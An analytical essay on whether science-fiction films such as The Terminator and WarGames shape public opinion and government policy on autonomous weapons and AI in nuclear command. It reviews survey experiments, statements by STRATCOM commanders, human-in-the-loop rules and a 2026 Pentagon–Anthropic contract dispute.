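Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, argued in the *New York Times* that people worry too much about rogue machines. He called this dangerous because "the stories we tell influence the decisions we make" about how AI systems should operate. In his view, the stories draw attention to the wrong danger and lead to worse decisions. Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young replied on Good Authority that people had assumed that stories had this influence without testing it, and described their own experiment.

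Finn's account of what the stories contain is well supported. Even supporters of a ban agree with him. *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a guest article in IEEE Spectrum, contrasts the evil machine of the films with the real threat, war between people. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. It argues that AI's main effect is on how people think about escalation and bargaining, rather than through launch decisions made by machines. A reader whose idea of the danger comes from Skynet will probably not think to ask whether AI wrote the summary the president is reading.

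Whether the stories crowd out other worries is much less clear. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks human extinction lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to relationships. If decades of films about rogue machines had seriously distorted people's priorities, extinction would probably rank higher. This is only indirect evidence, because people might worry even less about extinction without the films, and the question was not about weapons. At the Geneva talks, campaigners argued about law and human control while newspapers printed pictures of Terminators, which also counts against Finn's view.

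A smaller but more visible problem is that experts have to use part of a short interview to correct *The Terminator*, even if it helped attract the audience. Intagliata opened *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?*, an item for *Scientific American*, with Schwarzenegger's line "I'll be back". The first thing listeners then heard from Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, was "We are not talking about Terminator." In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Scharre likewise had to set aside robots that build other robots before he could explain that the technology changes *where* a human is involved.

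ICDS's *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018) quotes a passage from Scharre's book *Army of None* in which he also wonders what the debate would look like if James Cameron had never made *The Terminator*. Without such films, he asks, "would we fear autonomous lethal machines?" Nobody can test this directly, but landmines offer a comparison. In the 1990s campaigners persuaded most governments to ban anti-personnel landmines, which also kill without anyone choosing the victim, and they did so without the help of a famous film series. Article 36, the first organisation to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, compared them with existing weapons that a victim's presence sets off. Some movement against autonomous weapons would therefore probably have appeared without the films, perhaps sooner, because the fear of looking foolish held disarmament groups back.

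Carpenter's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) suggests that the influence may run the other way. American films and television offer many kinds of armed robot, some of them admirable, and she asks why the robot uprising became the standard reference in politics. She suspects that people were already uneasy about machines that decide to kill and picked the story that matched. If she is right, *The Terminator* is popular in these debates because people already had that fear, not because the film caused it. The film could also have added to the fear, and counting references to it would not separate the two effects.

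Defenders of the stories claim, more modestly, that fiction lets people without technical knowledge join the discussion. The ICDS article calls science fiction a common frame of reference for experts, officials and the public, and quotes Jacquelyn Schneider's complaint that no press article on AI in warfare can do without *WarGames*, *The Terminator* or *Star Trek*. Menadue (2017), in *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact*, defends the stories that reporters rush to mention whenever somebody calls for limits on autonomous weapons. Oguz goes further, arguing that such fiction does not exaggerate at all because it exposes the reasoning behind real weapons. That is hard to accept for *The Terminator*, in which a computer decides in a microsecond to exterminate humanity.

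It is plausible that the films interest people in military AI who would otherwise have ignored it, since people do use them to start conversations, but no one has shown this. Some films also give audiences more to discuss than others. The 1984 *Terminator* gives them almost nothing to say about delegation, because Reese never explains why anyone trusted Skynet. In *WarGames*, a general and a computer manager argue about whether to remove the missile crews, and viewers can take sides. A film can also offer a useful comparison without including an AI. When TIME asked Max Tegmark which science fiction best represents the likely future of AI, he chose *Don't Look Up*, a comedy about people who ignore a comet heading for Earth.

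## What surveys and experiments show about the public

In their answer to Ed Finn, Carpenter and Young relied on their own survey experiment, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 as "Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No". The experiment is still the closest anyone has come to testing whether films about dangerous machines change what people think of military AI. It found an effect only among people who watch a lot of science fiction, and even that effect is hard to interpret.

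### The list of films

Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which titles they had seen from a list of popular films and series, several of which featured killer robots. Half of the sample saw the list before the questions about weapons and the other half saw it afterwards, so it could prime only the first half's answers. The researchers also varied the name of the weapons, to see whether people objected more when they were called "killer robots".

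Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole, according to Young and Carpenter's account on Good Authority. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than others, and even more opposed if they had gone through the film list first. They call this effect among fans strong, but their account gives no figures for it.

The lack of an effect on everyone else is also uncertain. If we count answers simply as for or against, chance alone can easily produce a difference of five or six percentage points between two groups of 500. A real difference would have to be almost nine points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The label or the list is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on Americans in general, but the experiment could have missed a shift of three or four points.

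### Wary people may choose the films

Each person saw the list at a randomly assigned time, but people had chosen for themselves which films to watch. Those who already distrust machines may choose *The Terminator* and its sequels more often.

The table below uses invented figures to show how this could produce Young and Carpenter's results. It assumes a population of 1,000 people, 400 of whom are wary of machines. Half of the wary people watch a lot of science fiction, compared with one in six of the others. In this example, the films don't influence anyone, but the list of films reminds wary people of their existing wariness. This makes them a little more likely to oppose the weapons, whatever they have watched.

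| Invented group | People | Opposed if the list comes after | Opposed if the list comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy viewers who are wary | 200 | 75% | 85% |
| Heavy viewers who are not wary | 100 | 40% | 40% |
| **All heavy viewers** | 300 | 63% | 70% |
| Other people who are wary | 200 | 75% | 85% |
| Other people who are not wary | 500 | 40% | 40% |
| **All other people** | 700 | 50% | 53% |

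The heavy viewers are more opposed than other people, and the list moves them by seven points instead of three. In the population as a whole, it raises opposition from 54% to 58%, which a survey of this size could easily miss. The invented figures therefore show the same pattern that Young and Carpenter found, without any film having persuaded anyone. (The real effect on fans was presumably larger than seven points, since the researchers could detect it in a small part of their sample.)

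The films may still have had an effect. Years of watching them may have taught fans to see an armed robot as a threat, and the list may have reminded them of it. The results fit both explanations. Adjusting for age, sex or politics would help only a little, because the trait that matters is wariness. Measuring wariness in the same survey would not have shown whether it came before or after the films.

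Another difficulty is that the experiment used the same film list to remind people of the films and to identify the fans. People who have just said that they oppose killer robots may remember more robot films when they reach the list. The fans who saw the list last would then differ slightly as a group from the fans who saw it first, and the comparison between them would no longer be random. Researchers could avoid this by asking about viewing habits a few weeks before the experiment.

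Other American surveys have found that people who watch more science fiction are *more* favourable to AI, gene editing and robotic space probes. Self-selection may explain this too, if people who like technology also like films about it. Or the films may spread enthusiasm for technology as well as fear of armed robots, since many of them make machines look both exciting and dangerous.

### Opposition under any name

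Young and Carpenter's finding about the label confirmed an earlier one. In May 2013, a month after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began, Carpenter had the polling company YouGov ask 1,000 Americans about letting machines choose whom to kill. Half of them read about "weapons" in dry military language and the other half about "lethal robots". When she asked whether they supported the campaign for a ban, she used the term "killer robots" for only half of them.

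She reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter* that 55% of the whole sample opposed the weapons, 26% favoured them and 18% were not sure, while 53% supported the campaign. The wording made almost no difference to either answer.

When Carpenter wrote about the test on Duck of Minerva, a reader raised the opposite worry, that the name would remind people of the Terminator and make a serious subject look silly. She replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little sign of either. However, if the name alarmed some people and amused others, the average could stay the same, so her comparison can't fully rule out both effects.

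Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. In those she had analysed so far, opponents most often said that a machine cannot judge a situation as well as a person can. Many also mentioned accountability, empathy or the danger of errors. One person who was unsure thought it sounded like "too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life." References to science fiction were rare, and in the 2018 survey, too, only a few people gave it as a reason for their fear.

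These answers are good evidence of how people justify their opposition, but weaker evidence of where it came from. The political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that moral attitudes are often unconscious and therefore hard to put into words. A person who was frightened by a film at 12 might well explain the fear today by citing machine error.

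Carpenter found the strongest opposition among serving troops, but a representative sample of 1,000 Americans contains only a few of them, so the finding is not reliable. It is therefore weak evidence that experience of war shapes opinion more than fiction does.

Opposition is also common outside the United States. In December 2018 the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 61% opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 22% supported them. The campaign had an interest in the result, but the level of opposition is not far from what Carpenter found in America.

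It is less clear how firm this opposition is. In 2016 Horowitz repeated a version of Carpenter's question but asked some people to assume that the weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives. Those people were somewhat less opposed, and he concluded that opposition depends on the context. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter called this result unsurprising and objected to what Horowitz inferred from it. Horowitz and Carpenter were partly arguing about law, because a clause in the laws of war appeals to the public conscience, and campaigners for a ban cite it.

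Horowitz replied that when a question gives no context, people who oppose all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones, so their answers are weak evidence of what they think about autonomy. That is true, but his scenarios assumed the advantages that supporters of these weapons claim. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* objects that experiments like his mostly question Americans and often describe the targets as terrorists. This may make approval look higher than it is.

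In Horowitz's experiment, a sentence about protecting soldiers affected people's answers, so their opposition was not completely fixed. Films may have contributed to that opposition, but so may worries that researchers can vary in an experiment. *Algorithmic Aversion*, for example, examines three: that the weapons will cause accidents, that nobody will be responsible, and that being killed by a machine is undignified.

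### Influence without belief

Fiction can affect people even when they know it is made up. The political scientists J. Furman Daniel III and Paul Musgrave have proposed a theory of how this happens, and the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018) quotes their summary of it. They argue that people combine what they see and read, including fiction, into a mental picture that affects how they understand real politics. They call this picture a *synthetic experience*, and they reject the idea that audiences discard the fiction and keep only the facts. Someone who has never been inside Cheyenne Mountain might imagine the war room from *WarGames* whenever a false alarm is in the news.

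The theory is plausible, and Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues (2019) debated it with Daniel and Musgrave in *Popular Culture Matters*. But it doesn't predict how strong the effect should be or which opinions it should change. Young and Carpenter mention it as one way films could matter. Their results suggest that if synthetic experiences affect opinions on autonomous weapons, they do so mainly in people who have had many of them.

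Fiction has changed political opinions in experiments on other subjects. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments with dystopian stories. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action but did not reduce their political trust. These experiments are better evidence of an effect than a survey of fans would be.

Rebelling against a government is different from trusting a computer, so the result doesn't show that *WarGames* had a similar effect. It does suggest that researchers could easily ask the wrong question. The obvious expectation would have been that dystopian stories lower trust, and a study that measured only trust would have concluded that they had no influence. Jones and Paris also cite a 2007 article by Markus Appel and Tobias Richter, "Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase over Time". If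 the effects do increase, a survey that people complete a few minutes after a reminder may miss part of them.

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, studied how science fiction affects what people can imagine. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not taking science or engineering degrees, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after chatbots had become popular. They asked the students to describe a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

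Many of the students thought of *The Terminator* first when they imagined a bad future. About a third used a film as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would know the rest. One student answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were shorter and vaguer. One student mentioned better healthcare, education and security without describing a world in which people had them. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap".

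The students talked fluently about disaster but mostly didn't expect the events of the films to happen, although they thought milder versions of the same problems might. Counting how often people mention *The Terminator* would therefore overestimate how many of them expect its events to happen.

Of the 60 students, 45 said they did not like science fiction, but they still knew its plots. Americans who ticked few films on Young and Carpenter's list had probably also heard about Skynet from friends, jokes and headlines, so comparing them with fans may understate the effect of the stories.

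The interviews can't show that films caused the imagination gap, because disaster may be easier to picture than gradual improvement. Vicsek and Pinter also asked about AI in general, not about weapons. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis 2025), Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan surveyed people in India about how familiar they were with four narratives of armed AI. But people can know a narrative without believing it, as the students in Budapest did.

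### Military AI in nine countries

Autonomous weapons are only one military use of AI. In January 2026 Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers asked how appropriate it would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the military to use AI in six ways:

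- analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes
- recommending safe evacuation routes
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications
- identifying possible targets for air strikes
- suggesting options for attack during combat
- running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention

People in every country preferred the three uses that did not involve killing. The system that kills without human intervention was the least popular everywhere, but its average score fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). These scores look much more favourable than the 61% opposition that Ipsos found in 2018. Opinion may have changed since then, perhaps because of the war in Ukraine, but the questions and countries were also different. The 2026 question described a *defence* system that attacked enemy units on a battlefield,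 which probably sounds more acceptable than a lethal autonomous weapon.

Jungherr and colleagues then looked at which other opinions went together with support for the six uses. For each opinion, the table gives the average change in support, in points on the seven-point scale, for each additional point on that opinion's scale, with the other opinions, age, gender and education held constant.

| Opinion | Change in support |
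|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary | +0.17 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.10 |
| International rules and cooperation work | +0.10 |
| It is wrong to let machines decide on life and death | −0.01 |
| China, Russia and the United States behave responsibly | −0.02 |

The moral objection to machines that kill was almost unrelated to support for military AI in general. It was related to support for the fully autonomous system, but the perceived benefits of AI were about four times as strong a predictor. People apparently don't judge a program that reads satellite images as if it were Skynet. This counts against Finn's worry, at least in its broadest form, because if fear of killer robots distorted people's view of all military AI, the moral objection should have been more closely related to general support.

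Even more surprisingly, people who scored higher on risk were slightly more willing to let the military use AI. People scored higher if they agreed, for example, that AI could take away control over people's lives or threaten humanity's existence, which are the dangers in *Colossus* and *The Terminator*. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is powerful may not want their country to be without it when others have it. They also suggest that a high risk score partly shows that a person thinks AI is important.

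Some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question is, which would make unrelated opinions appear related. This could also explain part of the positive figures for benefits, risks and confidence in international rules, though probably not all of the large figure for benefits.

Jungherr and colleagues conclude that everyday experience of AI may influence views of military AI more than fears of killer robots do. But the table shows only that opinions about AI's benefits are correlated with support for military AI, not where those opinions came from. Some may come from using a chatbot and others from films. The survey had no question about what people had watched, and none of its six uses involved nuclear weapons.

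### A computer that controls a nuclear threat

In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz describe three experiments in which they asked people about nuclear weapons under a computer's control. Two were with the British public and one was with members of parliament (MPs). All three used a story set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

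All respondents first read a vague version of the warning that did not mention using nuclear weapons. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed that line. In one version people remained in control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically as soon as Russia's sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. Respondents who read about the automated system also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was switched on.

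The researchers surveyed 800 people in September 2023, each of whom read only one version of the explicit threat. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of an accidental nuclear launch over 13 percentage points higher than those who read that people remained in control, and the chance that Russia would carry out its threat about 12 points higher. About 20% of the first group strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 11% of the second.

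Some of the wording may have exaggerated the contrast, because it told people that a computer instead of Putin would make the final decision. In February 2024 the researchers removed that sentence and surveyed about 1,060 more members of the public. These respondents still thought the automated system was more likely to cause an accident and to carry out the threat, but it no longer made them significantly less willing to defy Putin.

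The 117 MPs questioned by the polling company YouGov in October 2024 reacted differently. On average they saw a high risk of accidental launch in both cases, 26% with people in control and 28% with the computer, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out either threat, at just under 40%.

Despite this, the share of MPs willing to defy the automated threat was about nine percentage points lower. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. All three experiments therefore give some support to Dr. Strangelove's argument that a machine makes a threat more convincing, though less than he claimed for it.

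The public's fear of accidents is what one might expect from people who had seen *WarGames*. Schwartz and Horowitz, whose paper opens with WOPR, Skynet and the doomsday machine, predicted this fear partly because popular culture presents automated nuclear weapons so darkly. They also expected people to worry because the technology is unfamiliar and because of real failures such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and ChatGPT's mistakes. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate these causes.

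The MPs' answers are weak evidence against films as the main cause of the fear. MPs have presumably seen about as many films as other people their age, so if the fear came mainly from films, they should have shown it too. But they may also be more confident that governments test such systems before using them, as Schwartz and Horowitz suggest, and this confidence could outweigh the films' influence.

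The design may also explain part of the difference. Each MP read both versions of the explicit threat, and some may have wanted to keep their second estimate close to their first. With only 117 MPs, the researchers could also have missed a modest effect. But the gap between 13 points and less than two is large, so the MPs probably worried less about the computer than the public did.

### The experiment nobody has run

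No known study has tested whether *WarGames*, or any other story about computers in charge of nuclear weapons, changes people's opinions. Young and Carpenter studied films but asked about autonomous weapons, while Schwartz and Horowitz asked about nuclear launches without varying what people had seen. Most research on attitudes to AI could not answer the question because it does not use experiments. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% were surveys and only 12.4% were survey experiments.

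A study that could answer it would need to control who watches the film:

1. The researchers recruit adults who have not seen *WarGames* and ask about their views on computers and nuclear weapons, and about their viewing habits, a few weeks in advance.
2. They randomly assign each person to watch *WarGames*, a film about a nuclear crisis with no computer in charge, such as *A House of Dynamite*, or a thriller about something else.
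3. They ask for opinions soon afterwards and again several months later, in a survey that doesn't mention the films.
4. They ask separately about intruders, false alarms and launches without human orders, and also whether people would support a law that kept the launch decision with a person.

The random assignment would remove the problem of self-selection, and the second nuclear film would show whether an effect came from the computer or from the thought of nuclear war. The separate questions would show what an ordinary viewer takes from the film. Reagan's officials responded to the break-in, while people who cite the film today usually mean the automated launch.

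The main obstacle to an experiment with full-length films is cost. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, researchers would need almost 1,600 people for each film, or about 4,700 in total, and each person would have to watch a whole film. The method is feasible, since psychologists have run a smaller experiment in which some people watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot and others watched a different film. Reminding people of a film they have already seen is much cheaper, which may be why researchers have relied on that instead.

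Even a perfect experiment could only measure how *WarGames* affects viewers today, who are familiar with chatbots and with 40 years of references to the film. To learn how it affected audiences in 1983, historians would need a poll about computers and nuclear war taken shortly before its release and repeated shortly after, preferably with a question about who had seen the film, but no such poll is known.

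## How officials and lawmakers use the films when they set policy on nuclear AI

General Anthony Cotton, who headed U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) until late 2025, used *WarGames* to reassure people about military AI, while campaigners and journalists mostly bring it up to make people worry. On 13 August 2024 he told reporters at his command's annual conference that they could visit his headquarters and "you will not see a WOPR there", according to The Washington Times (2024). Three months later he told an audience in Washington that there would never be one.

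### The half of WOPR that Cotton ruled out

Cotton made the second remark because he felt that people had misunderstood him. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) reported that he had told a conference in October that AI would improve his command's decisions but must never make them. Some people took this to mean that he wanted AI to decide on nuclear war. On 19 November a moderator at CSIS, a research institute in Washington, asked him how he would balance AI against human decision-making. He complained about the reaction and then made what he called his little joke for the day, according to the transcript, CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024). He guessed that most of his listeners would not recognise *WarGames*, so he explained that WOPR was "that AI machine that everyone is scared about" and said that STRATCOM did not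 have one and never would.

Cotton began his career commanding a missile crew at Minot in North Dakota, so he had once held the job that McKittrick abolishes in the film.

Cotton's joke addresses the fear that a computer will launch nuclear weapons. But before McKittrick connects WOPR to the missiles, it only works out war plans, and he tells his visitors that a president who had decided on war would probably follow them. At that stage WOPR is decision support, and the president and the missile crews are still in the loop. Cotton ruled out letting a computer launch weapons, but he said openly that he wanted help preparing advice for the president. He said that if the president told him his goal, he would much rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours.

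He can't have meant an attack already under way, because the missiles would land long before a couple of hours had passed. He more likely meant a slower crisis in which the president asks for something that existing plans don't cover. Faster staff work could then give the president more time to think, but it could also remove the time in which somebody would have noticed a mistake. Planners who spend two hours on an option question one another's assumptions. If software produces the option in two minutes, the president gains nearly two hours, but somebody has to spend part of that time asking the questions the planners would have asked.

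The comparison with WOPR is still somewhat unfair to Cotton. He talked mainly about sorting intelligence that his staff would otherwise throw away and tracking the state of his own forces, whereas WOPR simulates a third world war around the clock. He also knew that advice was the harder problem. In the October speech he asked for research into how AI might enter nuclear decisions indirectly and how errors might spread from one model to another. That request got much less attention than the joke. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024) told readers in its headline not to expect *WarGames*, and mentioned the options in minutes near the end.

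In August Cotton had said he hoped that China and Russia also understood why nobody should want a WOPR to decide on the use of nuclear or "even conventional weapons" without humans in the loop. His remark about conventional weapons went further than American policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

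### What his successor said

Vice Admiral Richard Correll, who had been Cotton's deputy, appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 October 2025 as the nominee to replace him. Nobody at the hearing mentioned *WarGames*, but Correll took the same position as Cotton. In the transcript, the committee's *To Consider the Nomination of Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll* (2025), Senator Tim Kaine asks him how AI could give the military an advantage. Correll replies that a human "will always be in the loop" and would make the decisions, while AI would manage vast quantities of data and supply "decision-ready information".

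At this hearing, Senator Jack Reed raised "the issue of Fail Safe", meaning the safeguards against an unintended launch, which Congress had ordered the Pentagon to review. The transcript capitalizes the term like the title of the novel, so someone counting references to films might wrongly include it. Reed asked whether the United States was in a great fail-safe position, and Correll said he was "absolutely confident" that it was in a good one.

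Senator Angus King also raised the danger from the first half of *WarGames*, a stranger getting into the military's computers, without mentioning the film. He said he could guarantee that somebody was attacking the nuclear command network at that moment, and asked whether the military hired people to try to break in. Correll said that it did. Correll had already told another senator that AI could learn the normal pattern of traffic on a network and alert an operator when something looked wrong. AI would then help keep out intruders like David Lightman, while a person would decide how to respond to each alert.

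King also raised the concern that presidents don't practice for a nuclear strike, a problem that a promise to keep a human in the loop does not solve. He had taken part in two exercises simulating a strike, and he understood that no president had joined one since Reagan. Correll thought the last was Carter, in 1977. King said that if he were president, he wouldn't want his first time in that room to be real. A president with no practice would probably rely heavily on whatever options appeared on the screen.

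As commander, Correll has described more clearly what might appear there. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports on a speech in Florida in which he said that AI will not replace humans for key decisions but could provide decision support and "wargaming systems" that quickly model missions for the leadership. A system that plays out wars to help leaders choose a plan is rather close to what WOPR was before McKittrick connected it. It could still be useful, since armed forces have always rehearsed their plans and a model that exposes a poor one could prevent a disaster. But a promise that there will never be a WOPR doesn't help anyone judge such a system.

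*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that "human-in-the-loop" is too vague a label to regulate by, because a system that only advises commanders may still shape a lethal decision. It proposes stricter oversight for any system that depends on modern AI, carries the risks specific to that technology, and contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a person supervises the system. The paper covers weapons in general, but a program that proposed nuclear strikes would meet its test, while one that only reported which bombers were ready to fly might not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* applies a similar idea to nuclear command. It proposes that STRATCOM and other agencies write common guidance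 for assessing AI, with stricter oversight where a failure could affect escalation.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required the companies developing the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. He had earlier watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, where Reagan had seen *WarGames*. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told the Associated Press that "if he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI", Biden "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film (Fortune, 2023).

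Reed was there, so there is little reason to doubt that Biden saw the film. But people have read too much into Reed's remark. He suggests that Biden was already worried and that the film added to his worries. He doesn't say that Biden asked a question afterwards, gave an instruction or changed a line of the order. Two days later, Fortune (2023) quoted the remark to support its claim that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign. Reed also had some reason to tell a good story, because he was promoting the order on the day it came out.

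A more ordinary explanation for the order is that the administration was already working on AI. According to Fortune, in the months before the order Biden's science advisers devoted two meetings to AI, his cabinet discussed it at two more, and he questioned technology executives and civil society groups about it several times. The White House had published a set of principles for AI in October 2022, nine months before the film reached cinemas, and announced in July 2023 that it was working on an executive order. The film may have made Biden more interested in the details, or more impatient, but the order would very likely have appeared without it. The evidence that the film influenced Biden is also thinner than the evidence for Reagan, since Kaplan at least reports that Reagan asked a general a question and got an answer.

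The film is even harder to connect with nuclear policy. The Entity seizes nuclear arsenals only in the sequel, which came out after Biden had left office. His order did lead indirectly to a rule about nuclear weapons, because it called for a memorandum on AI in national security. A framework issued with that memorandum in October 2024 forbids American agencies to use AI in a way that removes the human in the loop from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. But the wording comes almost unchanged from a Pentagon document of October 2022, before the film's release, so the idea cannot have come from the film.

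### Where the rule on human control came from

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which each administration sets out its nuclear policy, promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Earlier that year, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made nearly the same promise in a paper for the United Nations. They called it long-standing policy, and as Shanahan points out, their paper doesn't mention AI.

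This suggests that the rule grew mainly out of nuclear doctrine. American presidents have kept the authority to use nuclear weapons to themselves since the 1940s, and a computer that launched missiles on its own would take that authority away, as a rogue general would. The rule therefore protects the president's authority. It does not protect a missile officer's ability to refuse to launch on grounds of conscience, which was the safeguard that mattered in *WarGames*.

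In 2021 a commission created by Congress to study AI and national security recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House, Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill, which never became law, would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that launched nuclear weapons or selected their targets without meaningful human control. Its sponsors presented it as a way of turning the posture review's policy into law so that a later president could not quietly drop it. Markey said that humans, not robots, should hold the power to launch nuclear weapons, and his use of the word "robots" perhaps reflects the influence of films.

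Governments had more trouble agreeing on the principle with each other. The State Department invited other countries to join an American declaration on responsible military AI. An early version repeated the promise about informing and executing nuclear decisions, but according to Shanahan, the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In May 2024, American officials raised the subject with China at talks in Geneva, and China refused to accept limits. In August, The Washington Times reported that Chinese officials had argued that even discussing such systems would undermine deterrence.

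On 16 November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House summary quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Neither government has publicly explained why China changed its position. Perhaps China could accept a general principle because it revealed nothing about any particular system. For the same reason, neither country can check whether the other is keeping to the agreement, which is also not binding. Cotton made his joke three days later, just after the agreement and new American guidance on using nuclear weapons had both reaffirmed the human in the loop.

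Congress passed a weaker version of the principle the following month, in its annual defence act. By the end of 2024 there were at least five versions:

| Text | Year | What people must control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper by France, the UK and the US | 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Statement of policy |
| Nuclear Posture Review | 2022 | The same, for the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use | Policy that a later president can change |
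| Block Nuclear Launch bill | 2023 | The launch and the choice of targets for it | Never became law |
| Biden–Xi agreement | 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not binding |
| American defence act | 2024 | The actions that carry out the president's decision | Law, but worded as a statement of policy |

The most important difference is the word "informing". Suppose an AI system wrongly reports that an enemy is preparing its missiles, an officer passes the report on without checking it, and the president orders a strike. The two texts from 2022 arguably forbid this, because nobody controlled an action that was critical to informing the decision. The Biden–Xi agreement allows it, because a human made the decision, and so does the 2023 bill if a person also chose the targets and launched the missiles. But the 2022 texts are still vague, because "control" over a report could mean that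 an expert questioned it or only that somebody forwarded it.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution, by a large majority, on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it. Their opposition does not mean that they support automated launch, and the United States had already accepted in its own law the narrower principle that a person must decide. But the vote suggests that the two largest nuclear powers are more willing to promise that a person will decide than to let other countries discuss how their command systems use AI.

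None of the texts in the table refers to a film or a novel, and no known study has searched the debates behind them for such references. The texts don't mention the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 either, although these are better evidence for human control than any film. Officials who had read about those alarms may well have had them in mind, and others may have been thinking of WOPR. The wording of the texts suggests that they draw on military doctrine. Cotton explained at CSIS that officers must learn through the command system when to shoot, whether the order is authentic and when to stop. The military would need to make sure that crews accept an order to stop even if *Fail-Safe* had never shown what happens when they don't.

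*WarGames* seems to affect how officials explain the policy. Cotton chose WOPR because he expected people to be afraid of such a machine, and he used it to explain a rule that was already in force. If the public understands the policy as "no WOPR", an administration that wanted to relax the rule on launching might face an embarrassing comparison with the film, but one that wanted AI to write the president's options would hardly have to mention it.

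### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The argument over human control reached a much wider public in February 2026 through a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had a $200 million contract with the department. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote on social media that no company would dictate how the military made operational decisions, and gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. Anthropic then complained that the Pentagon's latest contract language included legal wording that would let officials ignore those limits "at will", Fortune (2026) reported.

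Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that today's AI is not reliable enough to replace the judgement of trained soldiers. He said his company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, called him "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally, according to Fortune (2026).

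The Pentagon and Anthropic had argued about a nuclear attack, although neither of Anthropic's two limits was specifically about nuclear weapons. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025. Michael asked Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles heading for the United States and an Anthropic model that could help stop them, and Amodei's answer outraged Michael. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a defence official's account of a January meeting at which the question was whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental ballistic missile. In the version Futurism quotes, the official summed up Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out". The accounts may describe two conversations, or one that people remembered differently.

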